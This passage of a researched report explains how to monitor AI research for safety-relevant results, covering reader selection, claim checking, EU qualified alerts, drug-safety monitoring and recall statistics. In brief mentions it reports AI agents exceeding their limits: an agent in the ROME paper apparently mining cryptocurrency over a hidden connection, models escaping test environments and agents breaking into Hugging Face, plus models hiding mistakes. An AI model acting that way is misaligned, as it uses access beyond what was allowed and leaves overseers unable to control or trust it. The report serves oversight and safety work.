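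Medical journals have also had trouble recognising exceptional papers. *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping* (Siler, Lee and Bero, 2015) followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals. Papers that editors rejected without review later received fewer citations on average than those they sent to reviewers, so the editors' quick judgements had some predictive value. But the three journals rejected the 14 most cited of the 808 manuscripts that were eventually published, 12 of them without review.

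Citations are a weak measure of importance for safety, and nobody seems to have tested whether experts can predict which safety results will change later decisions. If the pattern seen with citations also holds for safety results, experts would be more reliable at dismissing false alarms than at choosing the most important of the remaining papers. A group could then let any one reader keep a paper under consideration but require two to reject it.

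### What social media puts in front of readers

Experts who find papers through social media partly leave the choice of what to read to the people who post them. In *Tweets to Citations*, Weissburg and colleagues (2024) studied over 8,000 machine learning papers that two popular accounts had shared on X. The median shared paper received two to three times as many citations as the median paper in a matched group of similar papers that the accounts hadn't shared. But the people who run the accounts may be good at spotting papers that would have been highly cited anyway, and matching can't fully rule that out.

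An experiment in the life sciences avoided this problem by choosing papers at random. In *Controlled experiment finds no detectable citation bump from Twitter promotion* (Branch and colleagues, 2024), scientists with large followings promoted 110 papers on Twitter but not 440 others from the same journals and months. Immediately afterwards, people downloaded the tweeted papers 2.6 to 3.9 times as often as the others. Three years later, the tweeted papers had slightly more citations, but the difference could be due to chance.

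Downloads matter more than citations here, because a result has to reach a reader before anyone can detect it. The experiment is good evidence that a single post can change which papers people open. Posting can therefore shorten the detection delay, as it eventually did for ROME, but it also draws attention to whatever is already popular. A group that relies on social media should therefore have someone regularly read a random sample of papers that nobody has posted about.

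### Adding readers

Single readers make mistakes, so the usual advice is to use several readers, preferably with different backgrounds. There is good evidence for the first part of this advice. Gartlehner and colleagues (2020), in *Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies*, had 280 people screen abstracts for two medical reviews. A single reader missed 13% of the relevant studies, while two readers missed about 3%. If their mistakes had been independent, two readers would have missed just under 2%, so the mistakes overlapped only slightly.

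Adding readers may help less with newsletters than it did in the trial. There, both readers received the same abstracts and looked for the same thing, whereas newsletter writers miss most papers because they never see them. Suppose three experts each come across 5% of the month's relevant papers. If they find papers independently, they will together see about 14%. If they all follow the same accounts and newsletters, they may together see little more than 5%. Of the three newsletter writers, Clark and Gasteiger work at Anthropic, and Shah went on to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The reviewers at Arb Research used Gasteiger's links, so their picks aren't independent of his.

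Readers with different backgrounds could plausibly catch more safety-relevant results, but this is mostly untested. A network security specialist would probably have recognised the hidden connection in the ROME paper faster than an expert on training methods, and a researcher who studies dialects might notice that a toxicity filter fails on African American English. The cluster on forged images surprised the experts at Probasco and Schoeberl's six-person workshop, but this offers only a little support.

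A group could test with little effort whether readers from different fields find different relevant papers. It would give the same 200 papers to readers from several fields, have each reader choose independently, and count the relevant papers that only one reader found. A second reader from one of these fields should do the same for comparison, because any extra reader will find something that the others missed.

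## Checking a flagged result and deciding whom to tell

A reader uses the five questions in the draft criterion to decide whether a result would matter if it were true. If it would, someone has to find out how likely it is to be true and choose whom to tell. It makes sense to start with the quickest checks and stop when there is enough evidence for the action being considered. The times below are rough estimates.

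1. Read the whole passage in the latest version of the paper (ten minutes). arXiv keeps earlier versions, so a reader can also see whether the authors have corrected or softened the claim.
2. Write down what the authors observed and, separately, how they explain it (half an hour).
3. List other possible explanations, and what else should be true if each one is right (an hour or two).
4. Ask the authors for logs or data that would tell these explanations apart (one email, then days or weeks of waiting). A narrow request is easier to answer. The ROME team, for example, could be asked only for the commands that the agent ran.
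5. Find a team that had no part in the work to repeat the experiment (weeks, and sometimes a lot of computing power).
6. State a confidence in the claim and name the evidence that would change it (ten minutes).

### Abilities that seemed to appear abruptly

The following claim shows how these checks work, because researchers later reinterpreted it. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected tasks at which small language models failed and larger ones succeeded. They called such abilities *emergent* and concluded that nobody could predict them simply by extrapolating from smaller models. If that is right, a dangerous ability could arrive without warning, and tests on a small model would be little help in predicting what the next, larger one could do.

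In the full paper, but not in the abstract, Wei and colleagues caution that a test which accepts only exactly correct long answers may make gradual improvement look like a sudden jump.

The second check is to separate the scores from their interpretation. The researchers observed that scores on certain tests stayed near chance for smaller models and were well above chance for larger ones. The claim that the models had suddenly gained an ability was an interpretation of those scores.

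Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) developed the main rival explanation in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They argued that the choice of metric produced the jumps. Suppose a task has a ten-digit answer and a model gets each digit right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The model then gets the whole answer right with probability *p*¹⁰. Here are five invented models, from smallest to largest.

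| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single digits right | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| Whole answers right | 0.1% | 0.6% | 3% | 11% | 35% |

Accuracy on single digits rises in even steps, but the share of fully correct answers stays close to zero for three models and then rises steeply. A short test exaggerates the effect. On 100 questions, the second model would score zero more than half the time and appear to have no ability. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) adds that such a curve looks more abrupt when researchers test only a few points along it.

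There were other possible explanations. *Brain in a Vat* points out that training data from the internet may include the test questions, so a model could be remembering answers. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes a study by Lu and colleagues, who attributed the apparent abilities to a combination of memory, knowledge of language and learning from the examples in the prompt.

For the fourth check, Schaeffer and colleagues needed the models' answers. They could query OpenAI's GPT-3 models themselves but not Google's LaMDA, whose answers to BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, were already available. When they scored the same answers with smoother metrics, the jumps they examined largely disappeared. They also produced artificial jumps in image-recognition models by choosing a suitable metric. Rescoring old answers takes almost no compute compared with training a model,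 which is a good reason to ask authors for raw outputs.

Later work only partly supported them. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compared newly trained models with up to 32 billion parameters by *pre-training loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, instead of by size. Some abilities appeared only once the loss had fallen below a certain point, and smoother metrics did not remove this threshold.

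The same paper criticizes one of the smoother metrics, the Brier score. For a question with several options, this score adds up the squared differences between the probabilities a model gives and the correct ones (1 for the right option, 0 for the rest), so lower is better. On a test with four options per question, each correct equally often, a model that always puts 100% on the first option averages 1.5, while a model that always gives every option 25% scores 0.75. The second score is half the first, even though neither model's predictions depend on the question. A smooth improvement in the Brier score can therefore come partly from changes unrelated to the ability being tested.

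The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) also rejects the conclusion that the jumps disappear. It lists tasks that still show discontinuities, including modular arithmetic and French-to-English translation. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of the jumps as contested.

A careful reader today might be almost certain that the scores jumped as Wei and colleagues reported, about 90% confident that the choice of metric created or exaggerated many of the jumps, and only 15% confident that it explains all of them. These numbers are judgements, but writing them down lets the reader say what would change them. The 15% should rise if researchers can use small models to predict, in advance and on many tasks, when larger models will start to succeed, and fall if jumps keep appearing on long tests with metrics that reward a model only for telling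 right options from wrong ones.

The new interpretation changes the practical advice but doesn't remove the danger. If an attacker has to get ten steps right in a row, the success rate of the whole attack can rise sharply even if each step improves gradually. Evaluators are more likely to anticipate this if they measure single steps as well as complete tasks.

### How much a repeat should count

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change in confidence:

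new odds = old odds × (chance of this outcome if the claim is true / chance of this outcome if it is false).

Suppose a reader is 50% confident in a claim, or odds of 1 to 1. An independent team repeats the experiment, which would succeed 80% of the time if the claim is true and 20% of the time if it is false. A success multiplies the odds by four and raises the reader's confidence to 80%, while a failure lowers it to 20%.

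Suppose the original team repeats the experiment with the same faulty software, which would produce the effect 70% of the time even if the claim is false. A successful repeat then raises confidence in the claim only from 50% to 53%. A second paper that uses the first one's code and test questions may be nearly as uninformative, even if different people wrote it.

### Speed and certainty

Full certainty can take months, so the amount of checking should depend on what the group plans to do.

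| Action | Evidence it needs | Cost if the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| Note in a shared log | A quotation and one sentence on why it could matter | A few minutes |
| Private query to the authors or a developer | A clear account of what the authors observed, with the main rival explanations | Some of the recipient's time |
| Public post | The passage in its latest version, the rival explanations and any reply from the authors | Damaged reputations, and readers who stop trusting a sound method |
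| Formal alert | A named model, a specific harm and, if possible, logs or an independent repeat | Weeks of work for officials and the developer |

The classifier threshold of 1/(1 + *w*) applies here too, with *w* now measuring how much worse it is to stay silent about a true result than to raise a false alarm. For a private query, *w* might be 19, so a 5% chance that the result is true is enough to justify sending it. For a public post that accuses a company of a serious failure, *w* might be only 1.5, which raises the threshold to 40%. But *w* also grows with the harm at stake, so a weakly supported claim that a model helps people make a pathogen could justify a formal alert more readily than a well-supported claim about a minor fault.

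A careful post can also quote a passage and call it unverified, which requires much less evidence than claiming that an AI system tried to make money. When Alexander Long posted the ROME passage on X, he could be sure that the authors had written it, whatever had caused the mining.

### When to give private notice first

Some papers contain details that a reader could use to cause harm, such as a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards. The main argument for telling the developer privately is that a public post brings in new readers, as it did in the Twitter experiment with life sciences papers. If the developer can fix the fault within a few weeks, staying silent until then means fewer people learn of it before it is fixed. Security researchers have long done this with software flaws, and many set a deadline, often 90 days, after which they publish whether or not the company has acted.

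The case against delay is stronger for a published paper than for an unpublished software flaw, because the details are already out. People who look for such methods may have found them on the first day, so waiting mostly keeps the news from those who need to protect themselves. A private notice reaches only the companies the finder thinks to contact, although the same prompt may work on other companies' models. Some recipients will do nothing without public pressure. If the model's weights can be downloaded, nobody can repair the copies people already have, so delay achieves much less.

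A reasonable compromise is to write to the authors and all the affected developers at once, with a deadline of days or weeks. If the danger is pressing, the finder can immediately publish a warning that names the affected safeguard but leaves out the working details and the link. Authors can remove the details in a new version, but this helps only a little because arXiv still shows the old one. None of this is needed for a paper like ROME's, whose passage gives an attacker almost nothing to use.

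### Qualified alerts in the European Union

The most formal route is the *qualified alert* under the EU's AI Act. A scientific panel of independent experts can send one to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the Commission appointed the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, names Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as the panel's chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair.

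According to the European Commission's *Article 90* page, the panel can issue an alert if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model meets those conditions if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. "Reason to suspect" is a fairly low standard, so the panel doesn't have to wait for independent replication of the result.

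The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure.

1. Any members can start preparing an alert on their own initiative.
2. They write down the relevant facts, their reasons and the developer's contact details.
3. At least a simple majority of the panel votes for it, which means 31 of the 60 members.
4. The AI Office deals with the alert within two weeks of receiving it in full. If it asks for more information, the alert doesn't count as complete until the information arrives.
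5. The AI Office either closes the alert or takes action. It can demand documents from the developer, evaluate the model or require changes.

The two-week limit applies only to the AI Office. The regulation sets no deadline for the panel's vote, which could easily take longer.

An outsider who finds an alarming paper can't issue an alert and would have to persuade one of the panel's members, whose names the Commission publishes, to prepare one. The alert also has to concern a specific model. If a paper shows that a common training method teaches models to hide their mistakes, the problem might affect dozens of models, but the panel would still need to name at least one and explain the risk it poses in Europe.

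The AI Office's other channels aren't much help to a university researcher who has read a worrying paper about another group's model. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes three. The public complaints tool doesn't cover the duties of general-purpose model developers, the anonymous whistleblower tool is for people with a professional connection to a developer, and the third channel is for companies that build products on somebody else's model.

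### Whether a paper has ever led to an alert

No qualified alert seems to be publicly known, including any that began with a published paper. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, dated 25 November 2026, describes the panel's work so far without mentioning an alert. The panel may still have issued one, because the regulation doesn't expressly require it to publish its alerts. But the panel was then less than six months old and still defining its first tasks.

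The panel has helped with an inquiry that it did not start. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In some of these, it asked developers about security, outside testing and the monitoring of released models. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October and then contributed questions for OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had escaped from test environments. The Commission sent those questions on 6 November, nearly four months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

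Companies must report such incidents to the AI Office, and Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said they had done so. But she also said that the Commission lacked an overall view and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). One reason she gave was that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. If regulators can miss incidents that companies must report, they could also miss a safety-relevant result on page 15 of a preprint.

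### Britain and the United States

Neither the UK nor the US appears to have an equivalent of the qualified alert. The UK AI Security Institute is a government research body, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Neither is a regulator. Both monitor AI mainly by testing models, often with access that developers grant voluntarily. Their staff read research papers as part of this work, but neither body seems to have a published procedure that requires it to assess a paper and reply to the person who sent it.

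They may still be good places to send a result. Their researchers can try to reproduce it, sometimes on unreleased models, and they already know whom to contact at the main developers. Someone who wants a result independently reproduced may get that done faster this way than through a formal alert.

### How medicine watches its literature

Companies that sell medicines in the EU must by law search the medical literature for suspected side effects of their products and report the cases they find. If dozens of companies sold the same drug, each would have to find and report the same article, so the European Medicines Agency (EMA) does this work itself for widely sold substances. Its *Medical literature monitoring* page lists 309 groups of active substances and 100 groups of herbal ones. Companies are still responsible for all other substances and for any journals EMA doesn't search.

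The European Medicines Agency's *Detailed guide regarding the monitoring of medical literature* (2015) sets these time limits for the contractor that runs the service.

| Task | When |
|---|---|
| Search a large biomedical database | Every weekday, including bank holidays |
| Search two smaller databases, on pharmaceuticals and complementary medicine | Monthly |
| Review every record found | Within one calendar day of the search |
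| Create a report of a serious case | Within seven calendar days |
| Create a report of a non-serious case from Europe | Within 21 calendar days |
| Send the report to the national authorities concerned | Within one calendar day |

EMA searches for each substance's names and their synonyms. It generally doesn't limit the results by language or require any word about safety, so the search can find a side effect in an article about something else. That produces many irrelevant records, but people review all of them. In April 2024 EMA added MEDLINE, another large database. The existing search already found MEDLINE's articles, but MEDLINE makes them available sooner.

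Reviewers for the European Medicines Agency's (EMA) literature monitoring service first look at each article's title, abstract and keywords. They record a reason for each exclusion and obtain the full text of every article that reports or might report a case of a suspected side effect. If important details of a serious case are missing, the service generally asks the main author for them once. The reports go into EudraVigilance, the EU's database of suspected side effects, where the companies concerned can download them. EMA also publishes its search and screening results every day, so a company can check whether the searches found a particular article.

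The service created over 58,000 cases in its first ten years and sent more than 101,000 reports about them, including updates, according to the European Medicines Agency's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026). The annual report doesn't break these totals down by year, but the average is about 10,100 reports a year. EudraVigilance received almost 1.77 million reports from all sources in 2025, so an average year of literature monitoring would supply only about 0.6% of them.

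In drug safety monitoring, a single report is only a suspicion. The first readers can pass on weak evidence without causing much harm because later stages are so selective. In 2025, European Medicines Agency (EMA) staff reviewed 1,201 potential safety signals, which are patterns or findings that might point to a new side effect. The agency's safety committee assessed 60 confirmed signals from EMA and national authorities that year, and 26 led to a recommendation to change the information given to patients and doctors.

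### What machine learning lacks

No law seems to require anyone to search machine learning papers in this way. Three things that the medical system relies on would have to exist first.

Machine learning has no defined list of products. EMA can search for a substance by name because it keeps a database of authorised medicines and a substance stays the same for decades. But developers replace models within months, change them without changing the name, and release weights that other people modify and rename. Many important results also concern a method, such as a way of removing dangerous knowledge, rather than a particular model. A workable list would have to include the most widely used models and the methods developers rely on to make them safe, and someone would have to update it every few weeks.

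There is also no standard case report for AI. A valid report of a medicine's side effect needs an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspected medicine and a suspected reaction. An AI equivalent could include the model and version, what it did, the conditions, the evidence that the model was responsible, and who observed it. Somebody filling in this form from the ROME passage would have had to leave some fields incomplete, since readers still can't tell which model was involved, and would have had a specific question to send to the authors in January. The form would need to cover experiments as well as incidents, because many safety-relevant results are measurements of how often a safeguard fails, with no single event to report.

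The hardest gap to fill is the lack of a recipient responsible for assessing reports. National authorities and companies receive EMA's reports, and a committee has to assess the confirmed signals. The AI Office comes closest to this role for general-purpose models in Europe, but its two-week deadline applies only after 31 experts have voted for an alert. Researchers could draw up the list and the form themselves and begin searching next month, but they couldn't require anyone to read what they sent.

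## Estimating what was missed and how late the rest was found

Recall is much harder to measure than precision because nobody has a list of all the relevant papers. In the invented month of 8,000 papers, the looser filter flagged 430, of which 32 were relevant, and missed another 8. A group using the filter would know about the 430 and the 32, but not about the 8. (The numbers in this section's worked examples are also invented, except where a named study supplies them.)

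To estimate how many relevant papers it missed, the group has to read some rejected papers, run a second search or test its method on past results. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove that labels on flagged papers alone cannot put any useful limit on the number missed. Reading the flagged papers could not even rule out that all 7,570 rejected papers were relevant, because the flagged papers would look exactly the same if they were.

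### Reading a sample of the rejects

Suppose the group picks 300 of the 7,570 rejected papers at random, reads them and finds nothing relevant. If a share *q* of all the rejects is relevant, the chance of such a clean sample is about (1 − *q*)^300. The largest *q* that would still produce a clean sample 5% of the time is

*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.99%.

This 95% upper bound of 0.99% corresponds to 75 of the 7,570 papers. The filter found 32, so its recall is at least 32/(32 + 75), or 30%. The *rule of three* approximates the upper bound as 3 divided by the number of papers read.

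To show a recall of at least 70%, the group can work backwards. It needs 32/(32 + *m*) to be at least 0.7, where *m* is the number missed, so *m* can be at most 13.7. That is 0.181% of the rejects. The number of clean reads required is therefore

ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.00181) ≈ 1,650.

| Rejects read, none relevant | Most that could have been missed | Recall is at least | Reading time at two hours each |
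|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 75 | 30% | 600 hours |
| 600 | 38 | 46% | 1,200 hours |
| 1,000 | 23 | 59% | 2,000 hours |
| 1,650 | 14 | 70% | 3,300 hours |

Reading all 430 flagged papers would take 860 hours, so a convincing check costs several times as much as the search itself.

These figures are slightly pessimistic because the formula allows for drawing the same paper twice. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give a formula for samples without repeats. To rule out *m* or more missed papers among *N* rejects, it is enough to read *N*(1 − 0.05^(1/*m*)) of them and find none. Ruling out 14 or more takes about 1,460 papers. They also prove a lower limit for any procedure that assumes nothing about where the missed papers are and that succeeds 95% of the time when there are none. By their formula, such a procedure must read at least 490 or so papers on average, however it chooses them.

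Even a good filter may not produce a clean sample. This filter missed 8 papers. A sample of 300 would contain none of them about 72% of the time, but a sample of 1,460 would contain none only about 18% of the time. With the larger sample, the group would usually find a missed paper and be unable to claim 70% recall, although the true recall is 80%. Finding one relevant paper in the sample of 300 would raise the upper bound on missed papers to about 119 and lower the recall the group could claim to 21%.

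Some services might prefer to report *elusion*, the share of rejected papers that are relevant. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) says this measure is used mostly in law. Elusion can make a poor filter look good when relevant papers are rare. This filter's elusion is 8 in 7,570, or 0.1%, but a filter that flagged nothing would have an elusion of only 0.5%.

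The calculation also assumes that readers recognise every relevant paper in the sample. If they recognise only 80%, the 75 possible misses become 94, and guaranteed recall drops from 30% to 25%. Reading only abstracts would cut the work from two hours to about five minutes per paper, but it would measure only how well the filter finds results that abstracts mention. A reader who saw only the abstract of the ROME paper, for example, would reject it just as the filter did.

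A group that changes its filter after seeing what it missed needs a fresh sample to test the new version, as it would after changing a keyword query.

Spreading the reading over several months makes it more manageable. Suppose the group reads 300 rejects a month for six months and finds nothing relevant, while the filter finds 32 relevant papers each month. The upper bound on the total missed stays at about 75, but the filter's finds add up to 192, so average recall is at least 72%. Recall in some months could still be well below the average. In medicine, *Optimal database combinations for literature searches in systematic reviews* reports that a combination of three databases had an overall recall of 96% but a 33% chance of missing more than 5% of the references in any one review.

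A precise estimate of recall takes far more reading than a lower bound. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) calls for a random sample containing roughly 385 relevant documents, which gives a margin of error of about five percentage points. If 1% of documents are relevant, that means reading about 38,500. At the invented month's base rate of 0.5%, it would take 77,000 papers, or more than nine months' output.

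### Comparing two searches

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. *Capture-recapture* works for papers too. Suppose one search finds 30 relevant papers, another finds 20, and 12 appear in both. The second search found 12 of the first search's 30, or 40%. If it finds 40% of all relevant papers, its 20 finds imply a total of 50. In general,

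total = (first search's finds × second search's finds) / shared finds.

Together, the two searches found 38 different papers (30 + 20 − 12), so they missed about 12 and had a combined recall of 76%.

Small counts make the estimate unstable. *Coverage of the national surveillance system for human Salmonella infections, Belgium, 2016-2020*, which estimates how many infections official reporting catches, uses a version of the formula by Chapman that adds 1 to each count and subtracts 1 from the result. Here it gives 49 papers, with a margin of error of about 12. The true total can't be below 38, because the searches have already found that many.

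The method's main weakness is that it assumes the searches are independent. Suppose there are really 70 relevant papers, but 20 of them report the important result only in an appendix. If both searches read only abstracts, neither can find those 20. One search could still find 30 of the other 50 papers and the second could find 20, with 12 in common, so the estimated total would still be 50. Together they would have found 38 papers, and the group would report a combined recall of 76% when the true figure is 54%. Whenever both searches miss the same kind of paper, they overlap more than independent searches would, and the estimated total is too low.

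Searches can also overlap too little. If one mostly covers arXiv and the other mostly covers company reports, they might share only 5 finds, and the formula would give a total of 120. The best pairs of searches cover the same sources in different ways, such as a citation search and a program that reads full texts. Neither search should use the other's results, because the extra overlap would make both look more complete than they are.

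With three or more searches, statisticians can try to model how the searches depend on one another, but their estimate of what was missed depends on the model. *Regularization approaches in clinical biostatistics* describes two models, one estimating that the searches for a medical review had missed 82 articles and the other 127. For a second review, they gave 140 and 188.

### Testing on past results

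A group can also test whether its method would have found results now known to be important. It could run the search using only data available on 31 December 2025 and check whether the method flags the ROME paper. It would repeat this for other dates and results, counting all the flagged papers each time, because a method that flags every paper would also pass the test.

Such tests tend to overestimate recall because they measure it only on results that somebody noticed. Suppose a past year had 100 relevant results, of which 50 eventually attracted attention, and the method flags 40 of those 50 but only 15 of the rest. The measured recall is 80%, but the true figure is 55%. A gap like this is likely because both people and programs more easily notice results with a clear abstract, familiar vocabulary or a well-known author. The test also understates precision, because it counts the 15 relevant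 results that people overlooked as false alarms.

Hindsight can also affect the search, because someone who writes a query today knows that "scheming" became an important term. Database records change too. ETO's merged records combine the latest abstract with the earliest year, so a test restricted to 2025 could include an abstract written in 2026.

Language models make the problem worse because their training data may show which papers became famous, as with ROME. Removing the title and authors' names helps only a little, since the abstract may be enough to identify the paper. A model trained before the test papers came out avoids this, but it is usually older and may be less capable than the one the group intends to use.

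The cleanest solution is for the group to record its method and flagged papers each month, then check them later against results that others have found. This rules out hindsight, but it doesn't solve the problem of results that nobody notices. *LOCATE*, a study of continually updated medical reviews, offers a model. Each month, a reviewer recorded how many records each search retrieved and how many the team screened, read in full and included. The researchers then calculated the share of studies each search missed compared with a reference search. A group monitoring AI papers could create its own reference by searching one week's papers much more thoroughly than usual.

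### When to stop reading a ranked list

Some groups use a program to rank papers by likely relevance, and they read from the top of the list. The program learns from their decisions and updates the ranking as they go. The readers need a *stopping rule* to decide when they have probably found enough of the relevant papers. Researchers have tested such rules mostly on medical reviews, where people had already labelled every record.

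Callaghan and Müller-Hansen (2020), in *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews*, proposed a stopping rule based on the same reasoning as the sample of rejects. At some point, the readers stop following the ranking and read the remaining papers in random order. After each paper, they calculate how likely they would be to find so few relevant papers if recall were still below 95%. They stop when that probability falls below 5%. A variant applies the same test to papers read in ranked order. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen compared both with simpler rules on 21 collections of records, with 100 runs on each.

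| Stopping rule | Runs that missed 95% recall | Work saved |
|---|---|---|
| Test on randomly ordered papers | 3.3% | 15% on average |
| Test on ranked papers | 0.95% | 17% on average |
| 50 irrelevant papers in a row | 39% | 41% on average |
| Estimate the total from a first sample | 40% | Most often none |

Stopping after 50 irrelevant papers in a row saves the most work, but it fails far too often. A later commentary, *Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria* (Callaghan, Müller-Hansen and colleagues, 2024), reports that recall was 53% or less in the worst 5% of these runs. Estimating the number of relevant papers in advance fails because small errors in the estimate matter so much. In a collection of 20,000 papers with 500 relevant ones, an estimate from a first sample of 1,000 has only a 23% chance of both reaching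 at least 95% recall and saving some work.

The reliable rules save the least reading when relevant papers are rare, as they usually are in early detection. One of the collections had 47 relevant papers among 5,999. The readers reached 95% recall when they found the 45th, with 5,029 papers still unread. To confirm this, they had to rule out that three or more of the unread papers were relevant. They would need to read nearly 3,200 more papers without finding a relevant one, according to the formula for sampling without replacement.

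Repeated checking can also mislead readers. A common practice is to label a random sample in advance and stop as soon as the search has found the target share of its relevant papers. Lewis and colleagues show that this falls short of the target on average, because the team is more likely to stop when its sample happens to overstate recall. Suppose every document in a large collection is relevant and the target is 50% recall. A team marks ten documents at random and stops when it reaches the fifth. On average, the fifth of ten random positions is 5/11 of the way through the collection, so the team stops at a recall of about 45%. Lewis and colleagues propose rules that correct for this, and find that labelling a larger sample usually reduces the total work because the team doesn't read far past its target.

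Better rankings could save much more work if readers knew when to stop. *Don't Stop Me Now, `Cause I'm Having a Good Time Screening* covers 20 million stopping decisions in simulations on 81 collections. In the best quarter of runs, a reader who knew exactly when to stop would reach 99% recall after screening 32% of the records. But Callaghan and colleagues warn that reviewers can't assume such savings in a new review, because these calculations use collections where the ideal stopping point is already known.

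Reviewers often don't say which stopping rule they used. *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* found that of 96 reviews that automatically excluded records, 57 gave no stopping rule. *The AI risk repository*, a database of risks from AI, explains its procedure. The team labelled a random 1% of its search results (264 records), then screened in ranked order until it had found all the key papers, screened more than 10% of the records, screened at least twice as many records as the estimated number of relevant ones, and found no relevant ones in the last 50. Together these conditions are stricter than the 50-paper rule alone, but the 95% recall they aim for is a target, not a measured result.

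*Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (2026) argues against using recall at all, because recall counts every relevant study equally. A large trial can matter much more than several small ones, so the paper proposes stopping when the evidence is sufficient for the decision. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) weighs the cost of further screening against its value for the decision. The objection to recall is fair, since missing a broken safeguard is worse than missing a minor confirmation. But these stopping rules suit medical reviews better than early detection. After twenty trials of one drug, another can be almost redundant, but twenty papers about known dangers are little help in predicting whether the next paper describes a new one.

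### Reporting detection delay

The average delay can be very misleading because it leaves out results that were never found. Suppose ten relevant results come out on the same day. After 180 days, the group has found six of them, on days 1, 3, 7, 14, 30 and 65, with an average delay of 20 days. If the group had also missed the one from day 65, the average would have fallen to 11 days, and the service would have looked faster only because it had missed another result.

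It is better to report the share of all results that the group found within set periods. Here, the group found 30% within a week, 50% within 30 days and 60% within 180 days. The remaining 40% stay in the calculation as "not yet found", with a delay of more than 180 days.

In practice, results come out on different dates, so the group has had less time to find the newer ones. The *Kaplan-Meier method*, which medical researchers use to analyse survival times, allows for this. At each date on which the group finds something, it multiplies the share still unfound by

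1 − (results found that day / results still unfound and under observation).

Suppose the group finds two of ten results on day 5, leaving 80% unfound. Two of the other eight came out only 20 days ago, so they drop out of the calculation after day 20. The group finds three of the remaining six on day 30, which leaves 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, unfound, so the estimated share found within 30 days is 60%. Counting the two recent results as missed would give 50%, and leaving them out from the start would give 63%.

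This works only if the list includes results that the group found late or that others found first. Recent months will always look good, because any result already found in a paper published last month was found within about a month. A group should therefore wait for a fixed period, such as six months, before it compares one month's papers with another's. It should also allow for results that nobody has found. If capture-recapture suggests 50 relevant results and only 38 are known, the estimated share found within any given delay is at most 76%.

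The dates need clear definitions too, as the uncertainty over ROME's delay shows. A monitoring service can date its own work more exactly by recording when a paper appeared, when the program flagged it and when a person read the relevant passage. If the program flags a paper on the first day but nobody reads it for three weeks, the service needs more readers, and a faster program wouldn't help.

### What a monitoring service should publish

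Neither ETO's Research Almanac nor *The Guardrail* appears to report its recall in live use or how long after publication it detects papers. ETO's classifier has 80% recall, but that was measured on a test set. ETO's documentation lists a publication year for each article but not the exact date needed to measure a delay in days. Other trackers may report these figures, but a published classifier score doesn't mean that a service has measured its recall in live use.

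An honest service would publish these figures every month or quarter:

- the number of papers it collected, flagged and read, with the dates of any changes to its sources, query or model;
- its precision, and how often two readers agreed on what was relevant;
- the number of rejected papers it read at random, how many were relevant, and the lower bound on recall that follows;
- the finds of at least two separate searches, how many they shared, and what kinds of paper both would miss;
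- the share of known relevant results that it found within 7, 30 and 180 days, counting those it has not found;
- a list of the relevant results that others found first, with dates.
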